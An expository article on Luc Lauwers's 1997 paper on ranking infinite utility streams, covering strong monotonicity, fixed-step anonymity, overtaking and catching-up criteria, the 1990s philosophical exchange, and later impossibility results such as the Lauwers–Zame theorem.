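# Lauwers's "Infinite Utility: Insisting on Strong Monotonicity" and the ranking of infinite utility streams

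## The problem of endless utility and what Lauwers's paper argued

Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total utility, or well-being. This works when the totals are finite, but if the future never ends, the total can be infinite or the sum can fail to settle on any value, so utilitarians need another way to compare futures. *Infinite Utility: Insisting on Strong Monotonicity* (1997), a twelve-page note by the economist Luc Lauwers in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, addresses this problem for utilitarianism and other theories that add up value in finite cases. Lauwers kept the requirement that an outcome is better if someone gains and no one loses, and combined it with a stronger impartiality requirement than usual.

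The standard example compares two utility streams. A utility stream is an endless list of utilities, one for each date or generation:

(2, 2, 2, 2, ...)
(1, 1, 1, 1, ...)

Both sums are infinite, so the totals do not rank one stream above the other, even though the first has more utility at every date. Peter Vallentyne concludes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) that either summation does not apply in some infinite cases, or two units forever is no better than one unit forever. Other streams have no sum. For example, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... gives 0 if the terms are grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + ..., but 1 if they are grouped as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + ....

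Economists were the first to meet the problem, in Frank Ramsey's work of the 1920s on saving. They usually avoid it by discounting, which multiplies each later utility by a smaller and smaller factor so that the sum stays finite. But discounting favours the present. A discounter ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) only because the unit arrives sooner, whereas the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". The choice of rate also matters a great deal over long periods. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) reproduces figures showing that a dollar invested for two hundred years must return about 16 dollars to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and about 206 dollars at 2.7 per cent.

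### Conditions on a ranking, and two rules

The alternative is to rank streams without discounting. Researchers who attempt this list conditions that a good ranking should meet and then find out which of them can be met together. In the table, a location is whatever bears value in a comparison (a person, a date or a place), and a running total is the sum of a stream's utilities from the first date up to a given date.

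| Condition or rule | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity (most authors call it Strong Pareto) | If no location has less and at least one has more, the outcome is better. | (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). |
| Weak Pareto | If every location has more, the outcome is better. | (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...). |
| Finite anonymity | Swapping the utilities of finitely many locations leaves a stream equally good. | (5, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 5, 1, 1, ...) are equally good. |
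| Fixed-step anonymity | Rearranging utilities within successive blocks of one fixed length leaves a stream equally good, even if infinitely many blocks change. | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equally good, with blocks of two. |
| Full anonymity (often called Strong Anonymity) | Any rearrangement whatever leaves a stream equally good. | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...) are equally good. |
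| Overtaking | A stream is better if its running total is higher at every date from some date on. | (0, 2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...): the totals run 0, 2, 4, 6 against 1, 2, 3, 4. |
| Catching-up | A stream is at least as good if its running total is never lower from some date on. | (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is at least as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, ...): the totals run 1, 1, 2, 2 against 0, 1, 1, 2. |

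Strong monotonicity entails Weak Pareto, but Weak Pareto does not apply when only some locations gain. The table lists the anonymity conditions from weakest to strongest. A rearrangement is fixed-step if, for some number k and every n, it shuffles the first kn dates among themselves. Any finite swap qualifies, since k can be as large as the last date affected. Much of the literature omits fixed-step anonymity, the middle condition. For example, *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) still names finite and strong anonymity as the two main forms.

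Overtaking and catching-up treat ties in running totals differently. The running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equal at every even date, so overtaking does not rank the two streams. Catching-up ranks the first stream strictly higher because the second is behind at every odd date.

There is a further wrinkle with fractions. The streams (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) both sum to exactly 1, but the running total of the second never quite gets there, so overtaking ranks the first above it. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, avoid this by stating catching-up with a limit. On their version a stream x is at least as good as y when

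lim inf (as T → ∞) of Σ (xₜ − yₜ), summed over t = 1, ..., T, is at least 0.

A shortfall that shrinks toward zero then does not count, so the two streams are ranked equally good. The two versions of catching-up agree for streams of whole numbers.

### Why strong monotonicity excludes full anonymity

Consider these two streams:

x = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

x has 1 at the first date and y has 0, and they are the same at every other date, so x is better by strong monotonicity. But x is also a rearrangement of y. The 1 at date 2 of y moves to date 1, the 1 at date 4 to date 2, the 1 at date 6 to date 4, and so on, while the 0 at date 1 moves to date 3, the 0 at date 3 to date 5, and so on. Every utility in y moves to exactly one new date, every date is filled, and the result is x. So x and y are equally good by full anonymity, and no ranking can satisfy both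 conditions. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, credit the result to the philosopher Luc Van Liedekerke.

This could not happen with finitely many dates, because rearranging a finite list leaves its sum unchanged. In the infinite example, no utility moves more than two dates. The gain arises because some 1 crosses each date as it moves towards the present, and there is no last date at which an offsetting loss would have to appear.

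Weakening strong monotonicity to Weak Pareto does not save full anonymity. Lauwers's survey gives an example from the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel. Let the odd dates of a stream carry 1, 1/3, 1/5, ... and the even dates 2 − 1/2, 2 − 1/4, 2 − 1/6, .... Shift the even-date values two dates earlier (the first of them from date 2 to date 1) and the odd-date values two dates later, with the value 2 − 1/4 landing on date 2:

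before: (1, 3/2, 1/3, 7/4, 1/5, 11/6, ...)
after: (3/2, 7/4, 1, 11/6, 1/3, 15/8, ...)

The second stream contains the same values as the first, each exactly once, and is higher at every date.

Full anonymity is hard to accept even apart from these conflicts. Another of Lauwers's examples compares a stream in which 99 of every hundred generations live at level 1 and one lives at level 0 with a stream in which those proportions are reversed. Both contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and full anonymity makes them equally good. A utilitarian who wants to count how many generations fare well has reason to look for a weaker form of impartiality.

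### The exchange of 1991 to 1995

Philosophers reached the problem separately from the economists. Krister Segerberg described it in 1976, and Mark Nelson rediscovered it in *Utilitarian Eschatology* (1991). Nelson argued that if the future is infinitely long then, under easily met conditions, every action produces the same infinite amount of utility. A utilitarian would then have to judge all actions permissible, judge all impermissible, or give no judgement.

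Vallentyne (1993), in *Utilitarianism and infinite utility*, answered that utilitarians can tell such actions apart. Vallentyne's principle, which he labelled PMU*, is overtaking applied to actions: one action produces more utility than another if and only if there is a time after which its cumulative utility is always greater. An action is then permissible if and only if no alternative produces more. The principle tolerates a bad start. Compare

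a₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, ...)
a₂ = (3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, ...)

After four dates a₁ has a running total of 4 and a₂ has 12. From then on a₁ gains one unit on a₂ at each date, so both totals reach 20 at date 12. At date 13 they are 22 and 21, and a₁ stays ahead at every later date.

Vallentyne (1994), in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, supported the intuition behind the principle by comparing two readers in an endless library of numbered books. One reads the next two unread books each day, and the other reads only the next unread even-numbered book. Both read infinitely many books, but the first reads every book the second reads and all the odd-numbered ones too. By then Vallentyne had learned from John Broome that economists had written about the subject. Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker had both published criteria of this kind in 1965.

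The *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* printed four consecutive responses in September 1995. In *Infinite Utility*, Cain (1995) objected that Vallentyne had counted utility by date when a utilitarian should count it by person, and that the two methods can give different results. Cain's simpler example begins with one person. The population triples at the end of every month, and everyone lives for eighty years and one month. One action gives each person a month without a headache followed by eighty years with one, and the other gives each person a month with a headache followed by eighty years without. If each month counts as +1 without a headache and −1 with one, every person ends up with 1 − 960 = −959 units under the first action and +959 under the second.

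Overtaking favours the first action, even though the second looks plainly better. In the first four months there are 1, 2, 6 and 18 people in their first month of life, against 0, 1, 3 and 9 older people. The monthly totals are 1, 1, 3 and 9 under the first action, and −1, −1, −3 and −9 under the second. The order never reverses, because newcomers always outnumber older people by at least two to one. Under the first action, each person's eighty bad years do arrive, but the newcomers in each of those months outweigh them.

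Cain also raised a difficulty from physics. In relativity theory, observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Suppose an action causes an endless series of good events worth 1 each and an endless series of bad events, the first worth −1/2 and the rest −1 each. In one frame of reference, the first good event coincides with the first bad one, the second with the second, and so on, so the running total is 1/2 at every date. In another, the first bad event comes alone and each good event coincides with the next bad one, so the running total is always −1/2. Whether the action is better than doing nothing then depends on the frame. Cain still suggested that overtaking might be used where a person-by-person comparison does not settle the matter.

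Van Liedekerke argued that if impartiality between dates is central to utilitarianism, and impartiality means full anonymity, then Vallentyne's principle is not utilitarian, because it violates full anonymity by ranking x above y in the proof above. Ng (1995), in *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, replied by limiting impartiality to finite anonymity. He argued that one swap makes no difference to the value of a stream, but infinitely many changes of zero need not add up to zero, so utilitarians need not be indifferent to infinite rearrangements. On this view, they can keep both overtaking and strong monotonicity.

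In *Infinite Utility: Anonymity and Person-Centredness* (1995), Vallentyne granted that Van Liedekerke and Cain were each right about something important, but denied that this made the core idea of the 1993 principle less plausible than plain sum-ranking. He conceded a good deal on Cain's point, writing that "the spirit of traditional utilitarianism goes with the person-centered approach" (quoted in Jonsson's *Infinite utility*, 2021).

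### Lauwers's three claims

Lauwers had been working on the conflict since at least 1993. Vallentyne cited an unpublished paper of his from that year, subtitled "Strong Pareto Versus Time Neutrality." The 1997 note continues the exchange in the same journal, and its references include Nelson, Cain and Vallentyne's 1993 article. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan also published their own principles for infinite value in 1997. Lauwers knew that work in draft, since Van Liedekerke and Lauwers (1997), in *Sacrificing the Patrol*, list it as an unpublished paper. But the note's stated aims concern anonymity and do not single out Vallentyne and Kagan.

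Lauwers opens the 1997 note by claiming that finite anonymity "does not apply in an infinite framework". This is better understood as a complaint that the condition is too weak. It cannot mean that the condition is inconsistent there, because catching-up satisfies both it and strong monotonicity. Catching-up ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), although the two streams differ only in whether the good date in each pair comes first or second. Finite anonymity does not forbid this, because it requires indifference only when finitely many pairs are swapped, and turning one stream into the other means swapping them all. Lauwers's survey describes such a preference as a form of impatience, which opponents of discounting set out to avoid. Goodman and Lederman similarly object that a condition allowing rules so sensitive to order misses part of what Ramsey meant by impartiality.

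Lauwers's second claim is that fixed-step anonymity should replace finite anonymity. His disagreement with Ng here is quite narrow. Ng was right that infinitely many harmless swaps can add up to a real change, as the passage from y to x shows, but they don't always do so. Between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) the gap in running totals returns to zero at every second date, while between x and y it is 1 at every date. A rearrangement within blocks of length k leaves the running totals at dates k, 2k, 3k, ... unchanged, so no such rearrangement can turn y into x, and the proof against full anonymity does not apply to fixed-step anonymity.

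Lauwers proves the third claim, that fixed-step anonymity and strong monotonicity are compatible, by constructing a ranking that satisfies both. The ranking compares running totals only at multiples of a fixed number k. The construction is needed because the failure of one proof that the conditions conflict does not rule out another.

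## How to rank two streams by the fixed-step rule

Finite anonymity does not require indifference between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so the catching-up criterion can satisfy it and still rank the first stream higher merely because its 1s come sooner. Kamaga (2013), in *The Impossibility of a Fixed-step Anonymous Extension of the Catching-up Criterion*, calls this the drawback of finite anonymity, because the two streams are intuitively equally good.

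This pair reflects a general limit of catching-up. *Intergenerational equity and stationarity* (Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger, 2010) reports an earlier result of Mitra's that neither overtaking nor catching-up satisfies any anonymity condition stronger than finite anonymity. Anyone who wants more impartiality than finite anonymity provides therefore needs a different rule.

### Fixed-step permutations

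In symbols, a rearrangement or permutation π of the dates is fixed-step if there is a whole number k such that

π({1, 2, ..., kn}) = {1, 2, ..., kn} for every n = 1, 2, 3, ...

The permutation rearranges the utilities of the first k dates only within those dates, and it does the same for the first 2k dates. It must therefore also rearrange the utilities of dates k + 1 to 2k only within that block, and the same holds for every later block of k dates.

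The permutation that turned y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) into x = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) in the proof against full anonymity is not fixed-step. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, explains why this matters by tracking a single utility as the permutation is applied repeatedly. Under a fixed-step permutation, the utility stays in its block, so it returns to its starting date after at most k moves. Lauwers calls a permutation cyclic if every date lies on such a finite loop. Around a finite loop, no date can gain unless another loses. But under the permutation from y to x, a utility that starts at date 1 moves to date 3, then 5, then 7, and never returns. Lauwers proves that a permutation can turn some stream into one that strong monotonicity ranks higher if and only if the permutation contains an endless chain like this.

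### The procedure

Lauwers's 1997 note constructed the original rule, and later accounts set out its form. Write X(T) and Y(T) for the running totals of streams x and y at date T. In Lauwers's survey, x is at least as good as y if, for some k,

X(kn) ≥ Y(kn) for all but finitely many n.

The exceptions don't affect the ranking, because a larger k skips them. For example, Vallentyne's stream a₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, ...) is behind a₂ = (3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, ...) until date 12. With k = 13, a₁ is ahead at every checkpoint.

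To compare two streams in practice:

1. Choose k and work out the gap X − Y at dates k, 2k, 3k and so on.
2. If the gap is zero at every checkpoint from some point on, the streams are equally good.
3. If the gap is positive at every checkpoint from some point on, x is better. If it is negative at every checkpoint from some point on, y is better.
4. Otherwise try another k. If the gap keeps taking both signs whatever k is, the rule does not rank the streams.

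Two choices of k cannot give conflicting answers at steps 2 and 3. If k = 4 made x better and k = 6 made y better, then x would be both ahead of y and behind it at distant multiples of 24.

If one stream repeats every p dates and the other every q dates, k can be set to pq. The gap then changes by the same amount in every block, so it is always zero, always positive or always negative. The rule therefore ranks any two repeating streams, even if their utilities differ from the pattern at finitely many dates. Such differences shift the gap by a constant from some date on, which decides the ranking only if the gap between the repeating parts is zero.

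Kamaga and Kojima (2009), in *On the leximin and utilitarian overtaking criteria with extended anonymity*, define a stricter version. Stream x is better only if its total is strictly higher at every multiple of some k, and two streams are equally good only if their totals are the same at every multiple of some k. They note that Lauwers, like Fleurbaey and Michel after him, used the "at least as high" form.

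The two versions give different results when one stream never falls behind but its lead keeps disappearing. Let x have a 1 at dates 1, 4, 16, 64, ... and y have a 1 at dates 2, 8, 32, 128, ..., with 0 everywhere else. Then x leads by one unit at date 1, at dates 4 to 7, at dates 16 to 31 and so on, and the totals are level in between. Both kinds of stretch keep getting longer, so for any k, infinitely many multiples of k fall where x leads and infinitely many fall where the totals are level. Lauwers's version ranks x higher, because x is never behind and the totals never stay level for good. Kamaga and Kojima's version does not rank the pair. There is a case for leaving them unranked, since x's only advantage is that each of its 1s comes before the matching 1 in y.

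### Worked cases

In all four cases below, both versions of the rule give the same verdict.

| First stream | Second stream | k | Running totals at k, 2k, 3k | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 2 | 1, 2, 3 against 1, 2, 3 | Equally good |
| (2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 2 | 2, 3, 4 against 1, 2, 3 | First is better |
| 99 ones and then a zero, over and over | A one and then 99 zeros, over and over | 100 | 99, 198, 297 against 1, 2, 3 | First is better |
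| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) | (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 2 | 1, 2, 3 against 1, 2, 3 | Equally good |

The first pair shows why we may need to try more than one k. With k = 3, the gap at dates 3, 6, 9 and 12 is 1, 0, 1, 0, so the first stream is never behind but does not stay ahead. With k = 2, the gap is zero at every multiple of 2, so the streams are equally good.

In the second case, the rule's ranking follows from the two conditions that Lauwers wants to combine. Fixed-step anonymity makes (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) equal to (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and strong monotonicity ranks (2, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Any transitive ranking that satisfies both conditions must therefore place (2, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

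Overtaking gives the same verdict on this pair, but that verdict depends on the order of the dates. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, compare (3/2, 0, 1, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The first stream has the higher running total at every date, so overtaking ranks it higher. Swapping each odd date with the next even date in both streams gives (0, 3/2, 0, 1, ...) and (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The gap between the running totals is then −1, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and so on, so overtaking no longer ranks the streams. At even dates the gap is 1/2 both before and after the swap, so the fixed-step rule keeps its verdict, though it would not do so under every reordering of the dates.

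Full anonymity makes the streams in the third case equally good. Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, argues against this kind of indifference. In a finite population, anonymity gives equal weight to individuals and also to groups of equal size. For an endless sequence of generations, Lauwers measures the size of a group S by its asymptotic density, the share of early dates that belong to S as the cut-off moves further out:

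δ(S) = lim (as t → ∞) of (number of members of S among dates 1, ..., t) / t.

An event that happens once a week has a higher density than one that happens once a year, although both happen infinitely often. The good dates have density 99/100 in the first stream and 1/100 in the second. Lauwers concludes that impartiality should involve only permutations that preserve density. Fixed-step permutations preserve it because they leave the count unchanged at every multiple of k and change it by less than k in between, which doesn't affect the limit. But some other permutations also preserve density. The permutation from y to x does, because it moves no utility more than two dates, yet strong monotonicity still excludes it.

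Comparing long-run averages would also rank the first of these streams higher, at 0.99 against 0.01. But averages fail in the second case, because one extra unit doesn't change a long-run average. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) studies rankings based on such averages. It borrows the idea of regular checkpoints for a condition called fixed-step replication consistency, which cuts both streams off at multiples of some k and compares the streams formed by repeating those opening segments forever. Average-based rankings need a weaker Pareto condition than the one Lauwers insists on.

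The last pair in the table is Kamaga and Kojima's example. No permutation turns a stream of halves into a stream of zeros and ones, so impartiality between dates does not imply that the two are equally good. That verdict depends on adding utilities, since 1/2 + 1/2 equals 0 + 1. Kamaga and Kojima also define a narrower criterion, which allows a fixed-step permutation of each stream and then applies overtaking. It makes the same strict rankings as their version of the fixed-step rule but does not rank this pair.

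Another of their examples exposes a weakness in the rule:

x = (1, 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9, ...)
y = (1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/9, 2/9, 2/27, ...)

The totals are equal at every odd date, and x's total is larger at every even date, by 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27. With k = 2 the rule ranks x higher, but overtaking does not rank the two streams. Kamaga and Kojima use the pair to show that fixed-step criteria can rank more streams. But both streams sum to 3, so a utilitarian should call them equally good. Lauwers and Vallentyne avoided the same problem with fractions for catching-up by taking a limit, and taking a limit over multiples of k solves it here.

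### Why the rule satisfies both conditions

To prove strong monotonicity, suppose that no date has less utility in x than in y, and that date s has more. Then X(T) − Y(T) is never negative, and from date s onwards it is at least xₛ − yₛ, which is positive. So x is at least as good as y with k = 1. But y is not at least as good as x for any k, because every k has infinitely many multiples after s. So x is better than y.

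Fixed-step anonymity holds because a permutation with step k does not change a stream's running totals at k, 2k, 3k and so on.

A ranking must also be transitive. Suppose that x is at least as good as y with step k, and y is at least as good as z with step k′. Every multiple of kk′ is a multiple of both numbers, so at those dates, apart from finitely many exceptions,

X(nkk′) ≥ Y(nkk′) ≥ Z(nkk′).

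So x is at least as good as z with step kk′. For example, if one comparison uses every second date and the other every third, the combined comparison uses every sixth.

This argument would fail if the rule allowed any endless list of checkpoints. The totals of (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) are equal at even dates. The totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equal at odd dates, where both run 1, 2, 3 and so on. If both lists of dates were acceptable, transitivity would make (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) equally good, although the second has an extra unit at date 1 and is otherwise identical. The two comparisons share no checkpoint at which the totals of the first and third streams would have to be equal.

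In a 2009 paper, Lauwers calls a permutation variable-step if it shuffles utilities only within successive finite blocks, which may differ in length. He proves that every permutation of the dates is one variable-step permutation followed by another. A transitive ranking that is indifferent to all variable-step permutations must therefore satisfy full anonymity, so it cannot satisfy strong monotonicity.

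Kamaga and Kojima also show that any ranking satisfying four conditions must include all the verdicts of their version of the rule, though it may rank further pairs as well. The first two conditions are strong monotonicity and finite anonymity. The third is that if two streams differ at only finitely many dates, adding the same amounts to both, date by date, does not change their ranking. The fourth, weak fixed-step consistency, extends finite comparisons to endless streams. If one stream is better than another when both are cut off at date kn and followed by zeros, and this holds for every n, then the full stream must also be better. The same applies to "equally good". The result makes the rule's assumptions explicit, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that regular checkpoints are enough, because the fourth condition assumes that they are.

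### Why stop at a fixed step

Strong monotonicity allows more impartiality than the fixed-step rule provides, within limits that Mitra and Basu found and Demichelis and colleagues describe. A ranking that satisfies strong monotonicity can be indifferent to a set of permutations if all of them are cyclic and if combining or reversing them always gives a permutation in the set. The fixed-step permutations meet these conditions, but so do some larger sets.

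One larger set consists of all permutations that, for every n from some point on, shuffle the first n! dates among themselves (n! runs 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, ...). This set includes every fixed-step permutation, since n! is a multiple of the step length k once n is at least k. It also includes others, because the blocks between successive factorials grow without limit. Comparing running totals only at factorial dates would therefore give a ranking that satisfies strong monotonicity and a stronger anonymity condition than Lauwers's.

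Kamaga offers a practical reason for preferring the fixed step to the strongest possible condition. Fixed-step anonymity has an explicit definition, whereas Lauwers proved that no maximal anonymity condition compatible with strong monotonicity can have one. The factorial version is just as explicit, so this reason does not count against it, but Lauwers's argument from density does. Within each of the ever-longer factorial blocks, a permutation could move all the good dates to the front. A stream with one good date in every two would then have long stretches in which nearly all dates so far had been good, followed by long stretches without any good dates, and its good dates would no longer have a density.

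## What the fixed-step rule cannot satisfy or decide

The checkpoints k, 2k, 3k, ... depend on which date counts as date 1. When k = 2, for example, starting the count one date later moves the checkpoints from the ends of the original pairs of dates to the middles. The rule therefore conflicts with stationarity, one of the conditions from which the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting in the 1960s. Stationarity requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when a first date with equal utility in both is deleted or added.

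### Stationarity

The proof in Lauwers's survey uses three streams:

a = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), with 1s at the odd dates
b = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which matches a from date 3 on
c = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), with 1s at the even dates

Swapping the first two dates of a gives b, and swapping every pair gives c, so fixed-step anonymity makes all three equally good. Both b and c begin with 0. Deleting that date leaves

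b′ = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)
c′ = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

By stationarity, b′ and c′ are equally good. Since c′ is the same stream as a, and a is as good as c, b′ must be as good as c. Yet b′ has 1 at the first date and c has 0, and the two agree at every later date, so strong monotonicity ranks b′ higher.

The streams b′ and c are the x and y of the proof against full anonymity, so stationarity has brought back the rearrangement that the fixed step was meant to exclude. Demichelis and colleagues explain that if a stationary ranking is indifferent to swapping dates 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, it must also be indifferent to swapping dates 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Either set of swaps alone causes no conflict, but the first turns c into a, and the second then turns a into b′. Their combination is not cyclic, and Basu and Mitra, in *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Relations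 for Infinite Utility*, show that a transitive ranking with strong monotonicity can be indifferent only to cyclic permutations. Adachi, Cato and Kamaga (2014), in *Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams*, find that this restriction also holds under three weaker substitutes for transitivity.

Asheim and colleagues give a shorter proof that adds a date instead of deleting one. Putting a 0 in front of a gives (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is c, and putting a 0 in front of c gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By strong monotonicity, a is better than this last stream. Since c is as good as a, c is better than it too. The two extended streams are therefore not equally good, although a and c are. The proof uses only one impartiality judgement, that a and c are equally good. Anyone who accepts that judgement, which motivated Lauwers's rule, must give up stationarity or strong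 monotonicity.

Asheim and colleagues argue that a planner whose preferences stay the same over time needs stationarity to be consistent. The fixed-step rule can violate stationarity in strict rankings as well as in ties. At dates 2, 4 and 6, the running totals of (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) are 2, 4, 6 and those of (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) are 1, 3, 5, so the rule ranks the first stream higher. With a 0 added in front of both, the totals at those dates become 0, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 5, and the rule ranks the second stream higher. A planner facing the longer streams would choose the second, then start counting again one date later and switch to the first, although nothing had happened in the meantime.

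A defender of Lauwers should still drop stationarity. The planner can avoid switching by always counting from the same calendar date. The drawback is that planners who started at different dates could then disagree about the same future, and it is hard to see why any one starting date should be privileged. But the alternatives give up the judgement about a and c. Catching-up is stationary but ranks a above c. Asheim and colleagues propose a stationary version of overtaking that leaves the pair unranked. Demichelis and colleagues construct a stationary ranking that is indifferent to some infinite rearrangements, such as swapping each square-numbered date with the next one (1 with 2, 4 with 5, 9 with 10, and so on). However, every permutation it allows leaves infinitely many dates in place, whereas turning a into c moves every date.

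### Strong consistency

Kamaga and Kojima prove a similar conflict with a condition called strong consistency. The condition applies to two infinite streams that are each cut off at date n and followed by zeros. If the first shortened stream is at least as good as the second for every n from some date on, and better for infinitely many n, strong consistency requires the first full stream to be better.

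Their proof again uses a and c. If the cut falls at an even date, both shortened streams contain the same number of 1s, so they are equally good. If it falls at an odd date, a has one more 1. At date 3, for instance, the comparison is between (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...). The second stream is as good as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...), so strong monotonicity ranks the first above it. Since a is at least as good as c at every cut and better at every odd one, strong consistency ranks a above c. But fixed-step anonymity makes them equally good. Kamaga and Kojima add that the contradiction remains even if strong monotonicity is weakened to cover only gains at a single date.

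Strong consistency is the condition to drop here. a leads at each odd date only because the cut separates the two members of a pair, and c makes up the deficit at the next date. Counting this lead in a's favour means preferring the stream whose 1s come sooner, which is the impatience Lauwers objected to in catching-up. Weak consistency keeps much of the appeal of strong consistency. It requires a strict ranking only when one stream is better at every cut from some date on, and a tie only when the two are equally good at every such cut. Kamaga and Kojima show that weak consistency is compatible with both of Lauwers's conditions.

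The same reasoning counts against the "at least as high" form of Lauwers's own rule, which can rank a stream higher because of leads that keep disappearing. Someone who rejects strong consistency has reason to prefer Kamaga and Kojima's stricter version.

### Undecided pairs and the Lauwers–Zame theorem

Neither version ranks every pair. Divide the dates into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and let two streams take turns at having 1 throughout a block while the other has 0:

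x = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...)
y = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...)

| Last date of block | Running total of x | Running total of y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | −21 |

The lead alternates between x and y, and each lead lasts longer than the one before. Once the leads last longer than k dates, each one contains a multiple of k. So for every k, x is ahead at infinitely many checkpoints and y is ahead at infinitely many others. Long-run averages do not rank the two streams either, because the share of 1s in each stream keeps moving between about one third and two thirds.

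Different checkpoints would produce a verdict, but the choice would be arbitrary, because x is always ahead at dates 1, 7, 31 and so on, while y is always ahead at dates 3, 15, 63 and so on. Lauwers's survey describes the general problem in terms of decisive sets of dates. A set is decisive if being at least level at all its dates is enough to make a stream at least as good. Under the fixed-step rule, a set is decisive if it contains all but finitely many multiples of some k. To rank every pair in this way, we would need to declare either each set of dates or its complement decisive. Transitivity also requires the overlap of two decisive sets to be decisive. Mathematicians call such a collection of sets an ultrafilter. The kind needed here, in which no finite set is decisive, is known to exist only through the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule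 for making them.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking satisfying strong monotonicity and finite anonymity exists, but his proof used the axiom of choice and did not identify such a ranking. Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could construct one explicitly. William Zame and Lauwers independently confirmed this in papers published in 2007 and 2010. As Asheim and colleagues state the result, no definable complete and transitive ranking can be proved to satisfy the two conditions.

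Lauwers's version covers only streams of zeros and ones, and requires a strict improvement only when infinitely many dates gain and none loses. He shows that any complete ranking of these streams that meets this requirement and satisfies finite anonymity would yield a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers, chosen so that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and some outside it. Such a collection has no explicit description, so the ranking cannot have one either. This line of work, which Dubey and Laguzzi (2019) continue in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, also connects such rankings with sets that have no well-defined length or volume.

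The theorem weakens the objection that Lauwers's rule is incomplete. Finite anonymity is enough for the theorem's result, so catching-up and overtaking also have gaps, and returning to a weaker form of impartiality would not help. A ranking that exists but cannot be written down is no use to anyone choosing between policies. Lauwers therefore gives up completeness and attributes the gaps to taking an unbiased position. But the theorem does not show that any particular gap is unavoidable. For example, comparing totals at factorial dates keeps every ranking that Kamaga and Kojima's version gives and adds others, though it has the drawback for density already described.

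### Later versions of the rule

Fleurbaey and Michel took up Lauwers's idea in 2003 with a version of catching-up that compares totals at regular intervals. Much of the later work is about which assumptions lead to rules of this kind. Kamaga and Kojima give two sets of assumptions, which lead to rules that treat the streams (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) differently.

Kamaga and Kojima's fixed-step version of overtaking makes these streams equally good, while their narrower criterion, which rearranges within blocks before applying overtaking, leaves them unranked. The equal ranking follows from the assumption that agreement at regular checkpoints is enough. Kamaga and Kojima derive the narrower criterion by assuming fixed-step anonymity directly, along with strong monotonicity, weak consistency and the condition about adding the same amounts to both streams. Weak consistency does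 not rank these two streams, because the running total of the stream of halves is ahead by 1/2 at every odd date and level at every even one.

A utilitarian has good reason to prefer the wider rule. Both criteria rank the stream of halves higher if it gains any amount at the first date, and lower if it loses any amount. It would be odd to accept all those verdicts and still deny that the original streams are equally good. Catching-up does worse on this example because its verdict depends on the order within each pair. It ranks the halves above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) but below (1, 0, 1, 0, ...).

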